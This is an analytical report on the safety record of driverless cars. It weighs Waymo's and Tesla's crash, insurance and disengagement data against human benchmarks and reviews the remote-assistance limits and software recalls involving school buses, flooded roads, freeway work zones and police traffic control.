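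Judging whether a crash is reportable is subjective, so Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the federal data. They found such signs in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of the "maybe" group and 16% of the rest, and concluded that their count was, if anything, too high. But the last group was large, so the percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. If Waymo's driverless crashes were undercounted in the same proportion, the reduction would be about 64% instead of 68%.

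In the study's two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91% below the human one. Another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo car 13 times, 40% below the human rate, but with so few crashes the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. These figures give no sign that Waymo's cars are hit from behind more often than human drivers, despite a common suspicion that driverless cars brake oddly and cause such crashes. The study includes only three crashes with cyclists, too few to tell whether Waymo did better or worse.

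### Why San Francisco shows both −90% and −35%

The two sources broadly agree on Phoenix and Los Angeles but seem to contradict each other on San Francisco:

| City | Waymo's data: injury crashes | IIHS study: police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −71% | −76% |
| Los Angeles | −65% | −71% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −35% |
| Austin | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | −87% | Not studied |

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate in Austin 4% higher than the human rate, but this is based on only two crashes in about 555,000 miles, where the human rate would give 1.9. With one fewer crash, the rate would have been roughly 48% lower than the human rate.

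In San Francisco, much of the gap comes from comparing different outcomes. When Teoh and colleagues counted only injury crashes there, Waymo's rate was 0.31 per million miles, 76% below the human rate of 1.27. The 35% figure applies to all police-reportable crashes, most of which injure nobody. Waymo warns in its release notes that California's police records systematically miss crashes with only property damage, which makes human drivers look better on that measure. The IIHS data are consistent with this, as injury crashes make up 53% of the police-reported total in the San Francisco area but 29% in Phoenix, although Arizona's lower damage threshold for reporting explains part of the difference.

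Most of the remaining difference comes from the human benchmark. In Waymo's data, human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest is probably due to geography, since IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay. Most of Waymo's driving during the study was in the dense city, so its benchmark is more relevant in this respect.

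The data also cover different years, with 16 million San Francisco miles in the IIHS study, ending in 2024, and 82 million on Waymo's page. The IIHS sample has only 25 crashes, so allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%. The official estimate of human mileage in the area also rose 29% in 2024, which Teoh and colleagues think may be an error. Using the 2023 human crash rate instead, Waymo's reduction would have been 43%.

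The 35% figure for San Francisco is therefore a weak estimate of a real advantage, and the 90% figure depends heavily on how the benchmark is built. The IIHS injury figure of 76% is a sensible cautious estimate because it is not corrected for unreported crashes and its benchmark includes quieter areas.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide a way to compare crashes without relying on police reports. Di Lillo and colleagues at the reinsurer Swiss Re and at Waymo compared liability claims against Waymo's driverless cars with those against human drivers in the same postal areas. In a liability claim, someone seeks compensation from the other driver's insurer. According to Waymo's summary, the first study (2024) covered 3.8 million driverless miles and found 76% fewer claims for property damage and none for injury.

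The second study covered 25.3 million miles. Property claims were 88% lower than for human drivers overall, and injury claims were 92% lower. Claims partly reflect who was to blame, so these figures can't be compared directly with the crash rates. For example, a car that other drivers often hit from behind could have many crashes but few claims against it.

The second study also suggests that Waymo's newer vehicles explain very little of the difference. Waymo runs modern cars with good brakes and automatic safety features, while the human average includes older cars. When Di Lillo and colleagues separately compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% for property damage and 90% for injury, each only two points smaller than in the comparison with the human average.

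### Deaths

None of this shows that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes involving any Level 4 vehicle in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. But at the human rate in the study, Waymo's cars would have been involved in only about 1.1 fatal crashes over their 50 million miles, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes.

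At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. It includes deaths in the "serious injury or worse" group, so at most three of the crashes in that group were fatal. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 272 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than the national average. Waymo has driven almost that far, but its published data don't show whether anyone died.

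### Does it help that the cars are often empty?

A driverless car carries fewer people who could be hurt in a crash, and often carries no one. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their study were empty. Of the crashes with an empty car, 19% involved an actual or possible injury, compared with 45% of those with someone aboard.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) estimated how much empty cars lower the injury rate in driverless crashes. The study compared crash outcomes, which doesn't require mileage data, so it could include every company. Among the more severe driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, 28% involved an injury, compared with 66% of similar human crashes. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only cars with someone inside. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. This is only an estimate, because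 occupied cars may also take different routes at different times.

Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is a good answer because it shows the cars have fewer hard impacts as well as fewer people to injure. The reduction in injuries themselves should be somewhat smaller. If occupied cars were typical in the way Jang's figures suggest, Waymo's 82% would become about 72%. Also removing the correction for unreported crashes and the weighting by area, a deliberately harsh test, would still leave about 47% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

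Empty driving also adds traffic, because cars must travel to each pickup. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, each mile with a passenger would take two miles of driving in total. Injury crashes per passenger-carrying mile would still be about 64% below the human rate per mile.

### How far can outsiders trust the company's data?

Quartz (2026) reports calls for more independent evaluation, because much of the data, including both the crash counts and the mileage, comes from Waymo. The law requires Waymo to report crashes, and NHTSA can investigate if reports seem to be missing. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and IIHS had to rely on those figures too. A modest error in the mileage would make little difference, though. The reduction in injury crashes would disappear only if Waymo had driven fewer than 50 million miles instead of 271 million.

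The way companies describe crashes may also bias judgements about who was struck. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify crashes from the companies' descriptions, then compared the results with the coded fields of the same reports. According to the coded points of contact, the automated car hit the other party in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of those that way. Jang attributes this to how operators frame events. The IIHS researchers read the same kind of text, so that framing may have influenced their judgements too.

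Jang therefore used the coded contact points for the main analysis of rear-end crashes. Human-driven vehicles hit the car in front as often as another vehicle hits them from behind, a ratio of 1. For driverless cars in the more severe crashes, the ratio was 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.23). This supports the IIHS result without relying on the companies' wording.

Open data has also led to corrections. After two outside readers, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, contacted Waymo in 2024, the company revised its methods. It began counting injuries of unknown severity, which added several crashes to its total. It also introduced the weighting by area, which raised the benchmark and so made Waymo's record look better by comparison.

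### What the comparison leaves out

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in cities with almost no snow, so the comparison is fair in that respect but offers no evidence about northern winters. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human ones. If Waymo's cars drive more at night, when crash rates are higher, the human benchmark is too low and Waymo's true advantage is larger than it appears.

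Leaving out freeways is a bigger omission, because they accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crash involvements in the areas IIHS studied, and collisions there happen at higher speeds. Waymo plans to compare freeways separately when it has enough miles, so driverless freeway trips don't yet have a comparable safety record.

The average human crash rate includes crashes by drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A lower rate for Waymo shows that replacing average human driving with Waymo's would prevent crashes, but not that its cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. Nobody has reliable figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues add that a service isn't necessarily safe just because it crashes less often than humans do.

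Crash statistics leave out some kinds of harm. In March 2026, a Waymo car reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge (2026) notes that incidents like this rarely appear in the federal data. Neither Waymo's collision counts nor the police records for human drivers include ambulance delays. Waymo counts a collision when another vehicle hits its stopped car. It doesn't count a crash in which its car stops suddenly and two other vehicles hit each other while avoiding it, because police records also leave out a human driver whose car wasn't touched.

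### Other driverless fleets

The good results reflect Waymo's service as a whole, not one planning method, and they can't be extended to other companies. In the IIHS study, Cruise had 50 reportable or possibly reportable crashes, Zoox had 10 and the remaining companies had 10 between them. Without full mileage data, these counts don't measure risk, because a company with ten crashes may have driven very little.

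Early figures from San Francisco suggest that crash rates can differ widely between companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares Waymo's first million or so driverless miles there with Cruise's first 750,000 or so. Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

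Jang's analysis covers every company that reports to NHTSA. It finds that single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across oncoming traffic make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. But Waymo accounts for at least 79% of the driverless crashes in that comparison, so the analysis is mostly further evidence about Waymo's fleet.

Driverless trucks on American roads fall under the same federal order, which requires crash reports but not mileage, so the required reports alone aren't enough to calculate a crash rate. Waymo's record is also no guide to how safely trucks drive on freeways, where they do much of their work. The order doesn't cover robotaxis in Chinese cities, so none of these studies include their crashes. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report monthly mileage for each location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately.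 Researchers could then judge each fleet by its own record.

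## What can be learned from supervised and remotely assisted driving?

Waymo's crash rates describe cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Many other automated cars still have a supervisor in that seat, and driverless cars can get help from remote staff. Records of supervised and remotely assisted driving cover more companies, but they measure the people and the software together.

### How a supervisor hides the software's mistakes

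Leaving aside crashes that other road users cause, a supervised car crashes only when the supervisor fails to correct a dangerous mistake in time, so

crashes per mile = dangerous mistakes per mile × share that the supervisor misses

Suppose one system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its alert supervisors miss 1% of them. Another makes one every 100,000 miles, but its supervisors have come to trust it and miss 10%. Both crash once per million miles. Without supervisors, the first would crash ten times as often as the second.

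To separate the two factors, researchers have to know when the supervisor took over and what the software would have done next. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) tried to work this out for Waymo's cars around Phoenix. They studied 6.1 million miles driven in 2019 with a trained operator in the driver's seat, plus 65,000 driverless miles.

For each takeover, a simulation ran the same software version from the car's last position and speed, using the recorded sensor data. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user's recorded path, a model of how a person would have reacted replaced that path. In more than 99.9% of takeovers, the simulated car did not touch anything.

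The few remaining takeovers still more than doubled the number of contacts. The cars had 20 actual contacts, counting even light touches, and the simulations added 27. Two of the actual contacts would have been worse without the operator, so the researchers counted those as simulated:

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Vehicles crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
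| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |

The actual contacts alone understate the risk from crossing and turning vehicles, because the operators prevented most of those conflicts, which tend to be more serious. The main problem among the actual contacts was other cars hitting Waymo's cars from behind. Of the eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag, five happened only in simulation.

These results depend on Waymo's own model of human reactions. In one case, a car was coming the wrong way down Waymo's lane late at night. The simulated Waymo car stopped, and the other car hit it at 29 mph because the researchers assumed that its driver would not react. A more alert driver might have avoided the crash. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) nevertheless describes the method as highly credible, because the software really drives the car until the takeover.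 The study is now mainly useful as an example of the method, since its figures are for software from 2019.

### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road. Tesla promotes it as having nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post critical of the company, disputes this comparison.

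One objection to comparing crashes per mile is that drivers use different mixes of roads, and city streets are harder than highways. Tesla reported in October 2026 that 42% of FSD miles were off highways, up from 36% in November 2025. If crashes were four times as frequent off highways, a driver who did 42% of their miles there would have about 27% fewer crashes per mile than an equally good driver who did 70%.

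Teslas with FSD are also newer than the average car. The insurance study of Waymo implies that human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021 had roughly 15% to 20% fewer liability claims than average. On these rough figures, road mix and vehicle age together would explain less than a twofold difference.

The definition of a major collision matters too. If one side of the comparison counts only crashes that set off an airbag and the other also counts crashes after which a car needed towing, the first will look safer. Counting only airbag crashes also misses many collisions with pedestrians, which can cause severe injuries without setting off an airbag.

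Driver intervention is the most serious objection because better statistics on human crashes can't correct for it. FSD's record leaves out the crashes that owners prevented by taking over, and owners may also switch the system off when conditions look difficult. Even if a fair comparison found a ninefold difference in crash rates, it would show only that drivers crash less with FSD than without it. To estimate how FSD would drive alone, Tesla would have to publish data on takeovers and simulate what would have happened without them, as Waymo did.

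Federal crash reports provide a partial check. Carmakers must report a crash if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact and the crash hurt or killed someone or left a vehicle needing a tow (Lambert, 2026, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*). The 30-second window covers crashes in which the driver took over at the last moment. Tesla accounts for about 85% of these reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, but Lambert accepts that its cars probably also drive the most miles with such systems.

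Motorhead counts 950 crashes in which airbags deployed involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems from January to September 2026. Over a year, such crashes rose by 186% off highways and 160% on highways. The blog also reports that crashes grew faster than mileage, but a shift towards city driving could have caused that without any change in the software.

Tesla blacks out the description and software version in almost all its crash reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota hide almost no descriptions. Lambert identifies some of the fatal crashes by matching the time, city and vehicle with local news. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further cases involving FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's other driver-assistance system. Even if a system was on, it may not have caused the crash, and the missing descriptions make it hard for outsiders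 to tell.

Federal investigators can demand more information. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a critic of the industry, lists NHTSA investigations of Autopilot and of how FSD behaves at railway crossings. An investigation of a particular manoeuvre can reveal more about the planner than an overall crash rate can, although an open investigation doesn't establish a defect.

### Tesla's robotaxis and the Cybercab

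Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025 and began removing the safety monitors from the cars on 22 January 2026. By Motorhead's count, the driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September and had 24 reported crashes. Cars with monitors had another 19.

In July, Tesla cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). But the federal reports include three driverless crashes a month from May to July, so whether the claim is true depends on what counts as notable.

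Motorhead's argument that the robotaxis are becoming less safe is also doubtful. Driverless crashes rose to nine in August and six in September, but most of the driverless miles also came after Tesla's July statement. If both mileage figures are right, crashes per mile fell.

Some reported crashes are minor. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* summarises a Dallas case in which a robotaxi drove over a pothole at 29 mph and a passenger later alleged that they had sought medical care.

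Two million miles is too short a distance to give a useful estimate of a fleet's death rate. By the rule of three, a fleet with no deaths over that distance could still have a death rate more than 130 times the human average. Serious injuries are also too rare to compare over 2 million miles. At the human benchmark Waymo uses, average drivers would have about 0.4 serious-injury crashes in that distance, so they would probably have none.

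Injury crashes of any severity are frequent enough for a first comparison. Waymo's benchmark implies seven or eight in 2 million miles, and Motorhead mentions one in Tesla's driverless service. This is encouraging, but the benchmark is for the areas where Waymo drives. One crash is also compatible with a true rate of up to 2.8 per million miles. Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark is about 2.6, slightly below that upper limit.

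In five robotaxi crashes, three of them since January 2026, a remote employee was driving the car. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue before the employee took control, so the planner had got stuck but had not steered the car into anything. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a federal filing that classifies one Tesla crash as a remote operator collision. Motorhead found no crashes during remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

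Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, entered service in Austin on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened a review of how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition, supported by three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools. When NHTSA opened the file in October, it had not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

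The Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened in driverless service, at about 8 km/h or less, while both crashes with injuries happened in faster tests with a test driver. Calculating crash rates would require separate mileage for driverless service and for tests with a driver.

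### Why disengagement reports don't rank companies

California requires companies with testing permits to report *disengagements*, in which a safety driver takes over because of a technology failure or another concern. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) covers more than 9 million test miles in the year to 30 November 2025.

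The number of disengagements a company reports depends on how well its software drives, but also on how difficult the roads are and how soon its safety drivers take over. A company can therefore lower its count by testing on easy roads or, dangerously, by telling its safety drivers to wait longer. Waymo's simulations showed that most takeovers have little to do with crashes, although that study used a broader definition of disengagement than California's.

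The department says the reports are not designed for comparing companies. They leave out simulations, tests in other states and Level 2 systems such as FSD. Companies also don't have to report disengagements in services that run under a deployment permit.

California has proposed replacing the counts with more specific measures. One is hard braking, which it defines as slowing by at least 3 m/s, with deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. This measure doesn't depend on a safety driver's decision to take over, although another driver cutting in can cause hard braking. Companies would also have to report when driverless cars become immobilised.

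### Advice and remote driving

In remote assistance, staff can suggest a path, but the car's software does the driving and can reject the suggestion. In remote driving, staff steer, brake and accelerate the car themselves.

Markey asked seven companies about their use of remote assistance. Most said their remote staff only give advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that if nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla's letter describes remote driving as a last resort. Staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph.

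Communication delay matters much more in remote driving than in remote advice, because a car waiting for advice can still brake by itself. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives typical one-way delays of 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In 300 milliseconds, a car travels 4.2 m at 50 km/h and 1.3 m at Tesla's 10 mph limit.

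Mistakes by remote staff can still affect a car that checks their advice. One Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often staff help their vehicles. In its letter, Waymo calls the figure a trade secret and argues that it is not very informative, because the car resolves most questions before anyone answers. That is a reasonable objection to counting every request, but Waymo could still publish how often a car has to wait for an answer before it can continue.

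An earlier letter from Senator Edward J. Markey's office mentions an anonymous former Waymo remote worker who said they intervened about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The two figures may cover different events, so they don't show that Waymo under-reported.

The number of remote staff doesn't show how often Waymo's cars request help either. In February 2026, about 70 staff were on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each request took 30 seconds, they could have answered up to 1.4 million a week, or about one for every three miles the fleet drove, but they may have received far fewer.

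### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers were affected at one point. Traffic lights went dark, and the outage also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

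Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from staff before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. But they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

If 70 remote assistants each take 30 seconds per request, they can answer 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute, and after half an hour a new request waits about 13 minutes. A small team can normally serve a large fleet because cars need help at different times, but in a power cut hundreds of them need help with the same problem at once.

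SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, people had to retrieve the cars manually. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure. The two are hard to separate here, because Waymo had designed the cars to ask for confirmation in situations they could often handle alone. That caution was harmless while staff answered quickly. Waymo's remedy was partly a software change that gives the cars information about outages, so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out.

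More staff might not have solved the whole problem. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to move particular cars first. Helping each car separately makes that difficult. Zoox's letter describes another safeguard, making fewer robotaxis available when remote staff are busy. This limits new trips but doesn't help cars already stuck.

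Missy Cummings, a robotics expert at George Mason University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows a need to regulate remote assistance. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how many remote staff it has per car or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic.

### What the records reveal about the planner

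| Record | Evidence about the planner | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes under supervision | Mistakes that the driver also failed to correct | Takeovers and what would have followed |
| Simulated takeovers | Crashes the planner might have had alone | An outside check on how the simulated people react |
| Disengagements | Situations in which safety drivers lost confidence | Comparable roads and rules for taking over |
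| Crashes under remote driving | Some situations in which the planner got stuck | How often it gets stuck |
| Requests for remote help | Situations the planner finds difficult | Requests per mile, and how many cars had to wait |

Motional's letter gives a partial breakdown of its remote interactions. About 90% of those in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, which could include a badly parked van. After the company improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles, the share fell to about 6%. This suggests the planner improved at that task, but the share could also have fallen because cars began asking for help more often with other problems.

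## In which situations do driverless cars still fail?

Motional's figures on remote help show which situations its planner found difficult, but recalls and investigations show where driverless cars have made mistakes on public roads. Since 2025, the recurring problems have been stopped school buses, flooded roads, freeway work zones and police officers directing traffic. Almost all the detailed cases concern Waymo, but it also has by far the most recorded driverless miles in the United States, so the cases don't show that its rivals handle these situations any better.

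### What a recall means for a driverless car

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report the defect and its remedy to NHTSA. For an ordinary car, a recall usually means a trip to the dealer. Waymo owns its cars and changes their software itself, sometimes before it files the report. Its recalls since May 2025 include these:

| Filed | Problem | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hitting chains, gates and similar barriers | 1,212 |
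| December 2025 | Driving on past stopped school buses | 3,067 |
| May 2026 | Entering flooded lanes | 3,791 |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway work zones | 3,871 |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 |
| November 2026 | Misreading manual traffic control | 4,488 |

These totals count every car that ran the affected software, whether or not it made an error. They can't be added together, because many of the same cars appear in several recalls. Press reports also disagree about how many cars were recalled in November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 vehicles for each recall, which appears to be the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871, but that figure is from the June recall, which covered only fifth-generation cars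 able to use freeways without a driver.

### School buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses but then drove on too early. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars' software has a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a result, it sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on.

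The blocking feature had been in the software before without causing this behaviour. The fault came from combining it with the new prediction method, so testing that method alone might not have revealed it.

Waymo dates its taxis' first known failure around a school bus to 22 September. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* gives the same date for an incident in Atlanta that led NHTSA to open an investigation in October. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after the last car received the fix.

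Austin's school district reported five more violations to NHTSA in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Some of the cars involved might not have received the update yet, but that can't explain what happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

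An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus, and it sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The original fault may not have returned, because this time the car waited for an answer and then acted on the agent's mistake. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the car needed remote help. Human drivers on that street did no better, as five other vehicles also passed the bus.

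In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. It mentions 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The Austin figure had already appeared in coverage of the December recall, so it probably excludes the incidents of 12 and 14 January.

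Waymo told Axios that its updated cars handled stopped school buses better than human drivers. That is possible, given how often people pass stopped buses, but judging the claim would require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars meet, as well as how many they pass.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on faster roads, where a car can lose control.

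The sensors had therefore detected the hazard, but the car responded wrongly. A planner might behave this way if it treated deep water as a reason to slow down instead of a limit, much as a soft constraint penalises a car for crossing a line but doesn't prevent it. Waymo hasn't published how its planner weighs water, so this explanation is a guess.

The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May and asked for an amended report because Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy.

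A month after the restriction began, Waymo cars encountered floodwater in Atlanta. One had to be recovered and a handful of others were delayed, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas (SFist, 2026). The recall concerns faster roads, but neither account gives the speed limits on the flooded Atlanta streets, so the restriction may have failed there or may never have covered them.

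### Freeway work zones

Waymo restricted freeway driving three times in 2026, each time after its cars entered closed lanes or work zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the early events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into planned work zones. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures.

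On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that his car began to behave strangely as the lanes merged. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

Waymo gave two possible causes, which may have acted together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the work zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. For example, a car might enter a closed lane to avoid a merging lorry, although Waymo doesn't describe the hazards its cars were avoiding.

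Waymo's remedy included new software that recognised work zones better, ranked them higher among hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a work zone. It began installing the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, four days before the last car had the update.

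Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but that three more cars entered a coned-off closure a few days later.

Whether the November change also failed depends on the date of those last three entries. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) puts them on 5 November, before the change. Rivers, citing the recall documents, puts them on 9 November. The later date is more likely, since KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places them in the previous week.

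According to Rivers, a day after those entries a Waymo car on Highway 280 met police who were driving slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic. The car tried to pass them and briefly drove on the shoulder before the police blocked it.

### California's freeway ban

The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The ban covers Waymo's permits for both passenger service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered work zones where people were present. It told KQED that the latest incidents happened despite restrictions and corrective action after the events of 18 May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

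California strengthened its driverless-car rules in April 2026. The changes gave regulators new enforcement tools and were the most significant since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018, according to a hearing paper from the California State Assembly (2026).

Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

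On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes. Its interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, and on 30 November it was still working on a final one.

### Police directing traffic

Waymo's other November recall, filed the same day, followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

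These accounts suggest that the car stopped following the officer's signal once the officer was out of sight. A human driver would normally keep waiting, because a bus passing in front of an officer doesn't cancel the instruction. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November. They have been driving with the update for less than a month, which is too short to tell whether it works for such an uncommon event.

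### Collisions

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and both NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. Waymo said at the time that the child ran out from behind an SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. The child had minor injuries.

As in the parked-van case, a vehicle hid the pedestrian. The outcome depends heavily on the speed the planner chooses before anyone appears. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph could, with the same braking, have stopped in the same distance from just under 16 mph. Even if the car braked as well as it could, 17 mph may have been too fast beside a school. In late November, Claims Journal mentioned no findings from either investigation.

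Waymo's recall of May 2025 concerned less dangerous collisions, with chains, gates and similar barriers. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), it covered software released before 7 November 2024, so newer software had been available for six months when Waymo filed the recall.

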